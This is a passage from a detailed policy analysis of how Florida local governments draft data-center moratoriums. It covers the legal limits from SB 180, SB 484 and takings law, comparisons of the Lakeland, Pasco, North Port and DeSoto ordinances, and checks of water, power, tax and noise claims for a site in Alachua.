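Even if SB 180 does not block a moratorium, it must still pass the *WCI Communities* test, so the city must tie the pause to real work on new rules. A county draft that WWALS (2026) posted cites the case and adds findings about infrastructure, compatibility with nearby land and environmental effects. Much of the wording matches SB 484's findings, presumably because the drafters wanted to connect their pause to the new law.

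If SB 180 prevents a city from adopting stricter rules for small data centers before October 2027, a developer might argue that a pause to prepare those rules has no achievable purpose. But the city can prepare the rules now and adopt them once the restrictions expire. A 12-month moratorium that began on October 29, 2026, the earliest likely date, would end about four weeks after the restrictions in section 28 of SB 180 expire.

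The first Monday after those restrictions end is October 4, 2027. If the commission held a first reading that day and a second on October 18, an ordinance with the usual ten-day delay would take effect on October 28, only about a day before the moratorium ended. The city would have more time if the moratorium started later. Section 28 also forbids proposing stricter rules before October 1 but does not define "propose", so a city attorney might worry about how much work staff could do on a public draft before then.

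A landowner could also claim that the pause takes property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a regional plan, and landowners argued that a complete halt, even a temporary one, automatically required compensation.

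The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that courts should weigh the circumstances, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it did not make one year a constitutional limit. A Florida appeals court took the same approach in *Leon County v. Gluesenkamp* (2004), finding no taking where a court injunction had temporarily kept landowners from getting a building permit.

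A data center moratorium should usually survive this test. The halt around Lake Tahoe stopped practically all building on the affected land, while under a pause in Alachua, an owner of industrial land could still build a warehouse or factory, or continue the existing use. The owner might lose a profitable sale, but the land would still have substantial value.

Florida's Bert J. Harris Jr. Private Property Rights Protection Act of 1995, usually called the Bert Harris Act, can also require compensation for government action that falls short of a constitutional taking. The owner must show that a government has "inordinately burdened" an existing use of the land or a vested right to use it in a particular way. An existing use can include a future use that is reasonably foreseeable, suitable for the land, compatible with neighboring uses and already reflected in the land's market value.

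If the owner of the 104 acres tried to use that definition, the February listing alone would be weak evidence. The act excludes speculative uses, and a data center there looks fairly speculative without a buyer, an application or an agreement for the necessary power. A developer with a signed contract and completed engineering studies would have a better claim.

Under the Bert Harris Act, temporary effects generally do not count as an inordinate burden, but effects on development that last longer than one year may, depending on the circumstances. This is probably the best legal reason to choose 12 months. If Alachua adopted an 18-month pause like North Port's, or extended its 12-month moratorium by even a few weeks, landowners could argue that the delay was an inordinate burden, though they would still have to prove it.

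## Deciding what a moratorium covers

A data center moratorium has to specify which buildings it stops, at what stage, and for how long. In the summer of 2026, four Florida governments made these choices differently, each with a particular project in mind.

### Which facilities count

Lakeland, a city between Tampa and Orlando, at first planned to pause only very large facilities. Residents had just learned of Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center in the west of the city, and on June 12 commissioners told City Attorney Palmer Davis to draft a 12-month moratorium. Davis warned that a pause on all "data centers" could cover the city's many small buildings with harmless servers, possibly including City Hall. According to LkldNow (2026), a local news site, he preferred the state's 50-megawatt threshold and wanted to apply it to any other business needing that much power, out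 of fairness.

The draft that reached the commission in July was much broader. It used a state definition of a data center that has no minimum size and kept the 50-megawatt minimum only for other kinds of business. Under that draft, both a one-megawatt data center and a 60-megawatt steel mill would have to wait.

City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026) avoids covering City Hall by exempting server rooms, network closets and similar spaces that pass two tests. The space must be a minor part of a building whose main purpose is something else, and it must support the occupant's own operations rather than those of outside parties. A hospital can therefore add storage for its medical records. In July Davis described the question as whether a data center serves off-site users, which addresses only the second test. An AI company training models for itself in its own building might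 have no outside users, so only the first test would prevent it from being exempt.

The exemption still leaves some hard cases. A hospital that also stores records for a clinic across town is arguably serving an outside party. And because the exemption has no size limit, a university could add a large computing hall and call it incidental to teaching, at least until its total load neared 50 megawatts.

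Lakeland's commissioners adopted the moratorium 4-3 on August 3, and it took effect immediately. LkldNow (2026) reported that the three dissenters, Stephanie Madden, Mike Musick and Ashley Troutman, wanted a pause but thought this one was too broad. Troutman would have let smaller proposals go through ordinary review while the city studied the very large ones. Madden argued that a small data center in an existing warehouse might bring fewer trucks than another distribution center. Davis replied that the city's code did not list data centers as an allowed use, so staff already considered them prohibited. Staff also had no clear basis in the code for approving a small data center with outside customers while rejecting a large one.

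The dissenters had a fair point about the facts. Existing data centers in Lakeland may keep operating but may not expand. The best known, Cologix, draws about 350 kilowatts, or 0.7 percent of the state's 50-megawatt threshold, and uses barely more water than some single-family homes. City of Lakeland (2026) estimated the number of affected businesses as "minimal", which is probably right, but residents did not come to City Hall because of firms like Cologix.

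The city also didn't need such broad wording to stop Project Swan. Its developer, Tyler Lohmiller of Ryan Companies, told commissioners that the project would draw roughly 100 megawatts when fully built, twice the state's threshold. He also said it was "not an AI data center" but a site for cloud storage, LkldNow reported. A moratorium limited to AI data centers might not have covered the project, and a city can't easily check what software a tenant will run.

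### The size threshold

Pasco County, north of Tampa, paused data centers but exempted small ones. Its commissioners first considered exempting anything up to 10 megawatts, then lowered the limit to 2.5. They unanimously adopted the 12-month moratorium in July. Tampa Bay 28's *Zephyrhills City Council votes unanimously for 1 year moratorium* listed the hearing for July 14.

The disputed project was a data center near Interstate 75 and State Road 52. Its promoter was David Miltenberger, head of Stellaris Data Centers. He gave its size as 19.9 megawatts, told commissioners it would use none of the county's water, and asked for an exception (Cotey, 2026, *Data center moratorium stays on track*). At the final hearing, the county's planning director, David Engel, confirmed that the project "is inside this moratorium and cannot proceed" (Cotey, *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers*).

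Miltenberger's 19.9 megawatts was already about twice the earlier limit, so the lower limit did not decide his case. A 50-megawatt threshold would have exempted him. At an earlier hearing, a man who had built a smaller data center in the area asked Pasco to follow the state, which he said had "categorized a ban on 50 megawatts or more", according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium*. He misread SB 484, which regulates data centers of that size but does not ban them.

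The cut to 2.5 megawatts affects smaller projects. That much power could run about 25 cabinets of the densest AI chips or several hundred cabinets of ordinary business servers, not counting cooling. Developers below the limit still seem to face some restrictions, because commissioners added electronic waste disposal to the conditions that any agreement for an exempt data center would have to meet.

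Because of SB 484, a 50-megawatt threshold carries the least legal risk, but it can miss projects that are huge by local standards. Lakeland Electric's largest customer on a single meter, a complex owned by the supermarket chain Publix, uses about 18 megawatts, and Miltenberger's project would have used more. A low threshold would cover such projects but carries more legal risk.

Floor area is easier to check than electricity use, since anyone can measure it from the plans, but it is a poor guide to how much power a data center will use. Project Swan would have used 100 megawatts in about 500,000 square feet, by Lohmiller's figures, or some 200 watts per square foot. The 896,000-square-foot project in North Port would use an estimated 50 megawatts, or about 56 watts per square foot. Sierra Club made a similar objection to Alachua's draft comprehensive plan, which would limit a data center's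 floor area to a quarter of its lot. On the 104 acres along U.S. 441, that rule would allow about 1.1 million square feet. A data center that size would use around 63 megawatts at North Port's density and more than 220 at Project Swan's.

Any threshold also gives developers a reason to divide a project. A company that wants 80 megawatts could apply for 40 now and another 40 later on the parcel across the road. Under the state's definition, it could say these were two separate locations. To prevent this, an ordinance with an electric-demand threshold like the one the Sierra Club proposed also has to count the whole planned project, including adjoining land under the same control, and treat any later expansion as a new request. Lakeland's text addresses later growth by freezing expansion and "intensification".

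Madison County, on the Georgia border, included a clause in its moratorium to stop developers from disguising a data center as something else. Everyone who applies for a permit or rezoning must disclose in writing any intention to build a data center, and the county may deny a pending application if the applicant hid that intention (Madison County, 2026). County commissioners passed the moratorium 4-0 in July, according to WWALS's *Datacenter Moratorium Proposed* (2026). The clause should deter applicants from lying, but it would do less about a builder who honestly plans a warehouse and then sells it to a data center company.

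### Accepting, reviewing or approving

A moratorium can stop an application when it arrives, during staff review or only at the final decision. Lakeland's moratorium stops applications at all three stages and also refuses requests for utility service. Refusing utility service extends the pause beyond the city limits, where nearly 70 percent of Lakeland Electric's service area lies. Alachua also runs its own utilities, so a similar clause could matter for the 104 acres if most of the parcels turn out to be outside the city. But SB 484's land-use clause does not mention utility service, and a customer who was refused service might have objections that a landowner would not.

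A complete freeze saves staff time and keeps a developer from collecting favorable reports that later look like a promise. Under Lakeland's ordinance, a concept review or staff report creates no vested right, meaning a right to go ahead under the old rules. This clause closely fits Project Swan, because when the public learned of the project, the developer had reached concept review and asked the city to annex some land but had not applied for zoning.

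North Port had a harder problem because it had received a formal application, which arrived on the evening of July 20, according to the City of North Port's *Data Center Application Info*. North Port Holdings 300 LLC wanted to build seven buildings totaling 896,000 square feet, including about 123,200 square feet of offices, as part of a larger mixed-use development on 282 acres. Commissioner David Duval said the project's estimated 50 megawatts would be roughly enough to power every home in the city. On July 21, the commission voted unanimously to prepare an 18-month freeze that would include the application, according to *North Port headed towards data center moratorium* (Lechtenstein, 2026).

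City Attorney Michael Fuino advised against going that far. He said applicants ordinarily get a chance to correct problems staff find, and a total halt could bring a legal challenge. Suncoast Searchlight's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* (2026) reported his view that the city would struggle to win a case over banning a project already in the application process. After a nearly seven-hour hearing on August 31, commissioners compromised. They would accept no new data center applications for 18 months. Staff could keep reviewing this one, but the city could not give it final approval during that time. The vote was 4-1, and Doleatto reported that Demetrius Petrow voted no only because he wanted the project stopped completely.

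The compromise is sensible, but it may protect the city less than it seems to. Staff can learn from a real proposal while they write the rules, and the developer has a weaker complaint about due process. But the developer may spend 18 months paying engineers to answer the city's questions, then argue that it relied on the city's conduct. If the permanent rules don't clearly apply to pending applications, this project could be ready for approval on the day the pause ends.

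North Port's storm exemption is another weak point in its ordinance. To comply with SB 180, the ordinance exempts property "impacted" by hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, according to Suncoast Searchlight. The state law refers to "damaged" property, which is narrower, since a hurricane can affect land without damaging anything on it. When Duval asked whether the exemption would cover the data center site, Fuino said he did not know. Duval reasonably wondered how commissioners could vote without an answer. Lakeland's moratorium has no storm exemption, so an owner of damaged property there could invoke SB 180's explicit ban. The city's best reply is probably that its code already prohibited data centers, so the moratorium took nothing away from owners.

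North Port's commission scheduled the second reading for September 22. The city's page lists the meeting but not its result, so only the terms from the first reading are certain.

### Applications already filed

A moratorium takes weeks to pass, and developers can learn about it before the vote. Lakeland took 52 days to get from the June 12 instruction to the August 3 vote, partly because a newspaper failed to print the legal notice on time and the city had to move the hearings. If a pause covers only applications filed after adoption, anyone with an application ready can file during those weeks.

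Pasco made its moratorium retroactive to May 27, the day it first advertised the hearing. That seems fair, because a developer who filed after the notice had some warning. Lakeland went further and froze any application without a final decision, however old, unless the owner already has a valid vested right. Madison County also proposed to freeze pending applications, according to the draft from WWALS.

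Other counties set an earlier cutoff. Citrus County's attorneys said a proposed moratorium there would not apply to a rezoning at Holder Industrial Park because the applicant had filed before commissioners began discussing a pause, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. Palm Beach County's *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026) would cover pending applications that staff had not yet found sufficient, meaning complete enough to review, so rushing to file an incomplete application would not exempt a developer.

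It would also have helped in North Port, where it is unclear when the application became "pending". Suncoast Searchlight reported that the city had rejected an earlier submission and that the developer resubmitted it online minutes into the August 31 hearing. According to the city's page, staff found a July 20 application insufficient and the applicant has not yet replied.

DeSoto County, inland from Sarasota, let its disputed project continue. DCIP Group hoped to build more than a dozen gas-powered data centers on 1,300 acres. The county had supported the idea and tried to fast-track it, hoping for millions of dollars in tax revenue. In March it rezoned 34 acres at a closed power plant for the company, which then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres.

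After months of protest, county commissioners voted in June to have an ordinance drafted. On July 7, the county's Planning Commission, an advisory board, recommended that the pause last two years and include the pending rezonings. The county attorney recommended a one-year pause that excluded pending applications. Commissioners followed his advice on July 28, voting 4-0 with the fifth commissioner recusing himself, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026).

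The exemption was the cautious choice legally, but it meant that the pause did not stop the project residents were protesting. Commissioners still have to decide the rezonings and could refuse them. They will do so in a quasi-judicial hearing, where they act somewhat like judges and base their decision on evidence about the application. That hearing does not cover the 34 acres, which the county had already rezoned before it considered a moratorium.

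### Length, extension and early repeal

Davis told Lakeland's commissioners that 12 months appeared to be the norm. That length also matches the one-year threshold in Florida's property-rights law. Pasco's attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, said a moratorium could legally last only a year at a time, though commissioners could extend it later. The courts have not set so firm a limit, but following his advice is a reasonable way to avoid a legal dispute.

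Petrow favored an 18-month moratorium in North Port to give the city time to learn about data centers and refine its code, which did not define large data centers, according to WGCU's *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium* (2026). A landowner at the Pasco hearing asked for a longer pause of three to five years, partly to discourage buyers who were pressing her family to sell its farm.

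Adopting new rules need not take that long. Ormond Beach, on the Atlantic coast, also chose 18 months, but Observer Local News' *Ormond Beach to proceed with data center ban during 18-month moratorium* (2026) gives a schedule of less than six months, including state review, from a discussion on August 25 to new rules taking effect on February 13, 2027. A city that wants to allow data centers under conditions has more to write, however, because Ormond Beach had already decided on a ban.

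SB 180 is a better reason for a longer pause. Unless commissioners extend them, the one-year moratoriums in Lakeland, Pasco and DeSoto run out in the summer of 2027, before the state restrictions expire that October. For data centers under 50 megawatts, those governments may have to choose between extending the pause and adopting rules that a developer could challenge. If North Port passed its ordinance on September 22, its 18-month pause would last until March 2028, leaving more than five months after the restrictions end to adopt rules.

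A short pause with an option to extend is the usual compromise. DeSoto Commissioner Elton Langford said that "if we ain't got our ducks in a row" after a year, "we can extend it." Charlotte, North Carolina, extended its moratorium. The council began it on June 8 and voted on October 26 to let it run as late as October 18, 2027, a total of more than 16 months, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In Florida, a new hurricane could rule out an extension. Repeated extensions also make a pause look more like a ban, especially if staff have produced no draft rules.

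Ending a moratorium early is simpler, but the wording still matters. Lakeland's commission can end its moratorium by passing another ordinance. Under Clay County's ordinance (2026), the pause ends after 12 months or when new rules take effect, so commissioners don't need to repeal it separately. But a partial set of rules might end the pause too soon. If a county adopted noise limits in March and planned water rules for June, a developer could argue in April that the new rules were already in effect.

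### One 20-megawatt project in five places

Suppose a company applies to build a 20-megawatt data center on undamaged industrial land one month before the local moratorium passes. It plans to rent space in the data center to outside customers. The company has no final approval and no vested right.

| Place | Does the pause cover 20 megawatts? | What happens to the application |
|---|---|---|
| Lakeland | Yes, at any size | All work stops for up to 12 months |
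| Pasco County | Yes, the exemption ends at 2.5 megawatts | All work stops for a year, because a mid-June filing falls after May 27 |
| North Port, on first-reading terms | Apparently, at any size | Review probably continues, with no final approval for 18 months |
| DeSoto County | Apparently, but only for new applications | It probably goes ahead under existing rules |
| Alachua, if adopted | Probably, if the pause covers all data centers | No permit for 12 months; review depends on the wording |

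Lakeland's result is based on the text that went to the August 3 vote. The results for Pasco, North Port and DeSoto are based on news accounts of the decisions, and a detail missing from those accounts could change them. For example, North Port's commissioners wrote their compromise with one applicant in mind, and it might not cover another. In DeSoto, the county attorney said in June that the pause would not apply to pending projects, according to Suncoast Searchlight (2026), but the July reports mention only DCIP Group's rezonings. For Alachua, the closest guide is Ringersen's September motion, as The Independent Florida Alligator described it.

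A different filing date, project size or threshold would change the results. If the company filed two months before adoption, its mid-May application in Pasco would predate the cutoff and might escape the moratorium. If the project were 2 megawatts, the company could seek Pasco's exemption, but Lakeland's moratorium would still stop it. If all five places had used the state's 50-megawatt threshold, none of their moratoriums would affect a 20-megawatt data center.

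Alachua can write a strict clause on pending applications more easily than North Port could, as long as no one has filed an application in Alachua. A developer could still file one at any time before the second reading, which would remove that advantage.

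## Checking the claims about water, electricity and local revenue

Much of the case for a pause in Alachua is based on how a data center would affect the city's water, power and finances. The best-known figure in that debate is probably too high, but a data center could still use a lot of the city's water, depending on its cooling system.

### The million-gallon estimate

Dan Rittenhouse's estimate in May was 1 to 1.5 million gallons of water a day for a 200,000-square-foot building. In the comments under the Mainstreet Daily News report, a reader named Dennis called this nonsense because data centers recycle their water. One formula helps to test both claims:

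*liters of water per day = load in kilowatts × 24 hours × liters per kilowatt-hour*

The last term depends on the cooling system. A common estimate for evaporative cooling is 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and basic physics supports it. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat this way takes about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. The rest is water that operators drain from the system because minerals build up in it.

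At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, using one million gallons (3.785 million liters) of water a day corresponds to 2.1 million kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant load of about 88 megawatts. For 1.5 million gallons a day, the load is about 131 megawatts.

That is a lot of power for 200,000 square feet, between 440 and 660 watts per square foot. Project Swan in Lakeland would have used about 200 watts per square foot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a 560,000-square-foot data center in Logan Township, New Jersey, with up to 150 megawatts of capacity, or 268 watts per square foot. The 72-megawatt, 332,000-square-foot project in Florence, Arizona, described in Connect CRE's *EdgeCore Scoping 332K-SF Data Center in Florence*, comes to about 217.

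At 200 to 268 watts per square foot, Rittenhouse's building would draw 40 to 54 megawatts and use roughly 460,000 to 610,000 gallons a day with evaporative cooling. His estimate looks about two to three times too high, though very dense AI equipment could narrow the gap. An expert named Chien told FOCUS, for its report on a proposed Indiana data center, that energy demand is hard to estimate without knowing the type of data center.

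The broker's advertisement on Crexi, *12705 NW US Hwy 441, Alachua, FL 32615*, lists 282,597 square feet in 12 buildings, a substation on site, and "27 Megawatts now | Up to 57 Megawatts". The broker does not guarantee these figures, but a seller has little reason to understate them. With evaporative cooling, a data center using 27 megawatts would need about 308,000 gallons of water a day, and one using 57 megawatts would need about 651,000.

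Rittenhouse's figure for the whole site is up to six times as much, which comes to 6 to 9 million gallons a day. That implies at least 526 megawatts, more than nine times the maximum power offered in the listing. The residents' petition, *Stop Data Center Installation near San Felasco*, cites no source for its figure of up to 5 million gallons a day, which would take about 438 megawatts.

### Whether recycling solves the problem

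Dennis was partly right. An evaporative system circulates the same water many times, but some evaporates on each pass and the operator has to replace it. Recycling can save only the water that would otherwise go down the drain, which is about 0.3 of the 1.8 liters, so it would cut total use by at most about a sixth.

A closed-loop system saves much more because its liquid stays in sealed pipes, so the operator adds little after the first fill.

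Large companies have recently reported figures well below 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. Microsoft reported an average of about 0.3 for its 2024 financial year, and Amazon about 0.15 for 2024. But those averages include data centers in cool places that can use outside air for cooling for much of the year. An evaporative system in hot, humid Florida would probably use more, especially in summer.

A figure closer to closed-loop cooling comes from Fort Meade, a small city in central Florida that approved an agreement for a 4.4-million-square-foot data center expected to use up to 50,000 gallons of water a day, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). If its power density falls between North Port's 56 watts per square foot and Project Swan's 200, the project would use about 0.01 to 0.03 liters per kilowatt-hour. This estimate relies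 on forecast water use, and Florida's commerce secretary, Alex Kelly, called the project "fundamentally flawed".

| Cooling | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Load implied by 1 to 1.5 million gallons a day | Daily use at 27 megawatts | Daily use at 57 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1.8 | 88 to 131 megawatts | 308,000 gallons | 651,000 gallons |
| Microsoft's 2024 average | 0.3 | 526 to 789 megawatts | 51,000 gallons | 108,000 gallons |
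| Nearly closed loop, from the Fort Meade forecast | 0.03 | 5,300 to 7,900 megawatts | 5,000 gallons | 11,000 gallons |

The estimates in the first two rows are slightly high because the industry divides water use by the electricity that goes to the computers alone, while the listing's megawatts would also have to run the cooling and lights.

The choice of cooling system changes the estimated water use by a factor of 60, whereas doubling the site's power supply only doubles it. A developer's promise about cooling therefore matters a great deal, but only if it is binding. In a story the Boca Beacon carried, DCIP Group told reporters that its closed-loop system in DeSoto County would need far less water than other large projects. To make such a promise binding, the city or the water permit would have to set a limit in gallons.

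### How much water Alachua has

Alachua's water system could supply 3 million gallons a day before the city opened a new treatment plant and wellfield near Progress Park. The wellfield adds 1 million, and two more could bring the total to 6 million, according to Mainstreet Daily News' *Alachua unveils new water management facility*. These figures measure capacity, so actual pumping should be lower.

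The City of Alachua (2020) plans for at least 275 gallons a day per home, or 1.2 million gallons a day for about 4,300 households. Rittenhouse's estimate would therefore roughly equal the water use of all the city's homes combined. A 57-megawatt data center would use as much water as about 2,400 homes if it had evaporative cooling, but only as much as about 40 if it had the nearly closed loop.

The city's plan also halts approval of projects that have no reserved water once existing demand plus reserved capacity reaches 85 percent of permitted capacity. Approvals can resume when more capacity, or the money for it, is in place. If permitted capacity is now 4 million gallons, the limit is 3.4 million. Homes account for about 1.2 million of that, before any water for businesses. A 57-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling might fit under the limit, but it would use water capacity that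 could otherwise supply some 2,400 new homes.

Sierra Club reported that the city's draft comprehensive plan would require data centers to use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, but would not limit how much they use. Reclaimed water would spare the drinking-water supply, but the amount available depends on how much wastewater homes and businesses produce. Supplying 651,000 gallons a day could take more than half the wastewater from the city's homes.

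Cooling a data center with treated wastewater could also affect the aquifer, the underground layer of rock that supplies the wells. Tom Ridgik, the city's engineering supervisor, said the regional water district wants the city to replace every gallon it pumps out and that the city was replacing about 80 percent. If treated wastewater is part of that 80 percent, letting it evaporate at a data center would make the goal harder to reach.

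Alachua County's *Water & Aquifer Protection* (2025), a draft chapter of its climate plan, reports that groundwater pumping already keeps two local rivers, the Lower Santa Fe and the Ichetucknee, below their minimum flows. It also cites a projection that water demand in North Florida will rise 32 percent by 2045. Residents who face limits on watering their lawns have an understandable complaint about another large user, even if the first estimate was too high.

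### What a state water permit would require

Pumping a large amount of water in Florida generally requires a permit from one of the state's regional water management districts. For data centers of 50 megawatts or more, the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) requires a district to refuse the permit if the water use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning and the local comprehensive plan prohibit it. Because the statute joins zoning and the plan with "and", a developer might argue that a city has to prohibit the use in both.

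Otherwise, the district must grant the permit if the applicant proves that its proposed use:

- is "reasonable-beneficial", which roughly means an efficient amount for a reasonable purpose;
- will not interfere with anyone's existing legal use of water;
- is consistent with the public interest.

The applicant must use reclaimed water for some or all of its needs if a suitable supply is available and permitted, and pipes at the property line have enough capacity. The requirement applies only if the applicant can connect to the supply and if switching is feasible and compatible with any discharge permit it holds. A developer could avoid the requirement by choosing a site with no reclaimed-water pipe nearby. Alachua's draft plan seems stricter because, as Sierra Club described it, data centers would have to use reclaimed water regardless of these conditions.

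An application to use an average of at least 100,000 gallons of water a day must list every source, use and loss, and include a conservation plan that covers recycling cooling water, finding and repairing leaks, efficient fixtures and employee education. The 57-megawatt site would use well over 100,000 gallons a day with evaporative cooling, only slightly more than that at Microsoft's average rate of water use, and far less with the nearly closed loop.

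The district must hold a hearing before it approves a permit for a large-scale data center, no matter how little water the company requests. This gives residents another chance to object after the city has approved a project. The Miami Herald reported that the Southwest Florida Water Management District has to approve the Fort Meade data center's water use at a public meeting because of a rule the district changed in 2025. One opponent called the district's review one of their "last hopes".

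Business groups told legislators that these centers were overregulated, with extra permitting that other large industrial users do not face. The complaint has some merit, because a closed-loop data center requesting 10,000 gallons a day must have a hearing, while a food plant requesting the same amount may not need one. A rule based on water use alone would have been fairer.

The permit rules also leave out some projects that could matter in Alachua. At the 27 megawatts now listed, the site would be below the state's threshold, so the special conditions would not apply even if it used 308,000 gallons a day. A large data center that bought water from the city might not need a permit, since the city pumps the water under its own. It is also uncertain how strictly the districts and the state will apply the new conditions, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484*.

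### How a data center affects other people's electricity bills

To serve a large data center, a utility may have to build a substation, power lines or even a power plant. It usually recovers the cost through customers' rates over many years. If the data center doesn't pay its full share, or closes before the equipment is paid off, other customers cover the difference. A large new load can also raise the price of fuel or wholesale power.

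But a large, steady customer can also reduce bills. Suppose a utility has $10 million in yearly costs and sells 100,000 megawatt-hours, so it must charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then doubles its sales. If serving it adds $5 million in costs, the average falls to $75. If it adds $15 million, the average rises to $125.

Evidence from other states is mixed. Senator Bryan Avila, who sponsored SB 484, cited "dramatic increases" for customers in Virginia, though WUSF's report included no figures. Virginia belongs to PJM, a regional power market. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion in added costs for one year to data center demand. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand had generally seen smaller price increases over the previous five years. Florida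 has no market like PJM's, so Virginia's experience is only a rough guide.

SB 484 tries to prevent these costs from shifting to other customers. Each public utility had until October 1, 2026, to file a tariff (a schedule of prices and terms) for customers of 50 megawatts or more. The Florida Public Service Commission, the state regulator, must approve it. The tariff must "reasonably ensure" that each of these large customers pays its full cost of service, including new connections, transmission and generation. Other customers must not bear the risk that a large customer fails to pay.

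The commission may approve several ways of doing this, including upfront payments for construction, financial guarantees and long contracts with fees for leaving early. Another is a take-or-pay charge, under which a company that reserves 50 megawatts but uses only 20 still pays for 50. The law also protects the utility's ability to cut power to a large customer to keep the grid stable in an emergency.

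When he signed the bill, Governor Ron DeSantis said that individuals should not pay "one more red cent" for electricity because of a hyperscale data center. The law is weaker than that, because "reasonably ensure" is open to dispute and the commission does not have to use all of these tools. It still gives customers of the utilities it covers fairly good protection.

### City-owned utilities and the Alachua site

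SB 484's electricity rules do not cover city-owned utilities because they use the existing definition of "public utility" in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), which excludes municipalities and rural electric cooperatives. So the state would not require the City of Alachua to have one of the new tariffs if the city supplied a data center with electricity. The city would have to write its own protections into its rates or its contract with the developer. Sierra Club objected that the draft plan has no firm rule making the company pay for infrastructure upgrades.

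The risk could be large because the city buys its electricity wholesale. Under a contract that ended in March 2022, it paid Gainesville Regional Utilities, the neighboring city's utility, a constant $58 per megawatt-hour, according to Alachua County Today. If the city committed to buy 50 megawatts around the clock at that price for a data center that used only 20, the unused 30 megawatts would cost about $15.2 million a year, or roughly $3,500 per household. The city could resell some of the power and businesses would share the cost, so the loss per household should be smaller. A take-or-pay contract would make the data center pay for the unused power instead.

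It is unclear which utility would serve the 104 acres. The City of Alachua and Duke Energy Florida's *Joint Petition to Approve Territorial Agreement* (2016) divides the area into exclusive territories but does not identify the site's parcels. Each utility serves some of the land between U.S. 441 and the railroad. The site has highway frontage, and theBrokerList's *Data Center Development Site* advertises a rail connection, so the site could be in either utility's territory.

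A third possibility is Clay Electric, a cooperative that once served areas inside Alachua's city limits, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-94-0861-AS-EU* (1994). City staff could probably settle this quickly by checking the parcel numbers. Annexing the land would not change the answer, because the boundary in the agreement with Duke does not move when city limits do.

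The state's tariff rules would apply to a data center of at least 50 megawatts if Duke serves the site, but not if the city or Clay Electric does. They would not apply to a 27-megawatt data center whichever utility served it, even though 27 megawatts is about four times the average draw of all the homes in Alachua combined.

### Taxes and jobs

Property tax is a fairly strong financial argument for a data center. The site has been for sale since July 2023 and is only 13 percent occupied, according to Crexi. LoopNet (2023) gave the assessed value of one of its two parcels as about 2.7 million Canadian dollars, or roughly US$2 million. At an illustrative city tax rate of $5 per $1,000 of value, that parcel would bring the city about $10,000 a year, while a data center with a taxable value of $300 million would bring $1.5 million a year.

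The revenue would probably fall over time, because Florida also taxes business equipment and servers lose value quickly. If $200 million of the $300 million were equipment and its value fell to $50 million, the city's yearly revenue would drop to $750,000 unless the company bought new servers. The county and schools would also collect taxes, so the total local gain would be larger than the city's share.

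If the city's own utility served the site, the city could also profit from selling the power. At a steady 57 megawatts, a margin of $2 per megawatt-hour would earn about $1 million a year. For a small city, this could matter nearly as much as the property tax.

Tax breaks could cancel some of these gains. The petitioners' worry about county incentives can't be tested yet because without a developer there is no agreement. Florida also exempts some data centers from state sales tax, but since 2025 new projects have needed at least 100 megawatts of computing load to qualify, so a 57-megawatt project in Alachua would be too small. A local property-tax exemption would cost the city more directly. In the example above, a full exemption would reduce revenue by $1.5 million in the first year.

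The case on jobs is weaker. The Arizona project would have ten buildings with 50 employees each, or 500 jobs. At the same number of jobs per square foot, the existing floor space in Alachua would support about 425. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it relies on a developer's projection and many large data centers need far fewer people. DeSantis also disputes supporters' job numbers. Alachua's three big distribution centers together had more than 2,500 jobs.

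Construction would bring more work, perhaps hundreds of jobs for a year or two. Local electricians, hotels and restaurants would benefit, although a small city would probably need many specialized workers from elsewhere. The fairest way to judge a data center is against other businesses that might use the land. It would bring in much more revenue than a mostly empty industrial site, but a busy factory could employ more people and use less power.

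Florida should have better evidence by July 1, 2027, the deadline for the state to receive an independent study of large data centers' effects on taxes, electricity rates, natural resources and public health. Until then, a city has to rely heavily on developers' numbers, and it may not be able to share them, because a company can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for up to 12 months. SB 484 kept that period but removed the option of a second 12 months for data centers.

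### Noise, generators and on-site power

The residents' petition compares a data center's constant sound to a helicopter hovering in the distance. Large cooling fans can make a steady hum that bothers close neighbors, particularly at night. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A level of 70 decibels at 100 feet, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, would be around 30 decibels at two miles, as quiet as a whisper.

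Low-pitched sound carries farther than this estimate suggests, and a site with hundreds of fans has many sources of sound rather than one. But the petition also claims, without evidence, that inaudible sound causes heart palpitations in children and inner ear damage within two miles. The hum near the property line is a more realistic concern. A city can measure it and require a developer to model it before construction.

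Backup generators are loud and release nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide near the ground. A 57-megawatt data center might need around 20 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, plus spares. Their yearly emissions are usually limited because they run only during outages and regular tests. In Indiana, a man named Sinclair asked how much of these gases a proposed data center's generators would emit, FOCUS reported.

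Some developers plan to generate most of their own electricity, which protects other customers from many grid costs. *Texas developer proposes multibillion-dollar data center to be built in rural DeSoto* (Llovio, 2026) describes a design that includes an on-site power plant and uses reclaimed water. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a developer in Vineland, New Jersey, promised to generate 85 percent of his project's power, use no water for cooling and keep emissions close to net zero.

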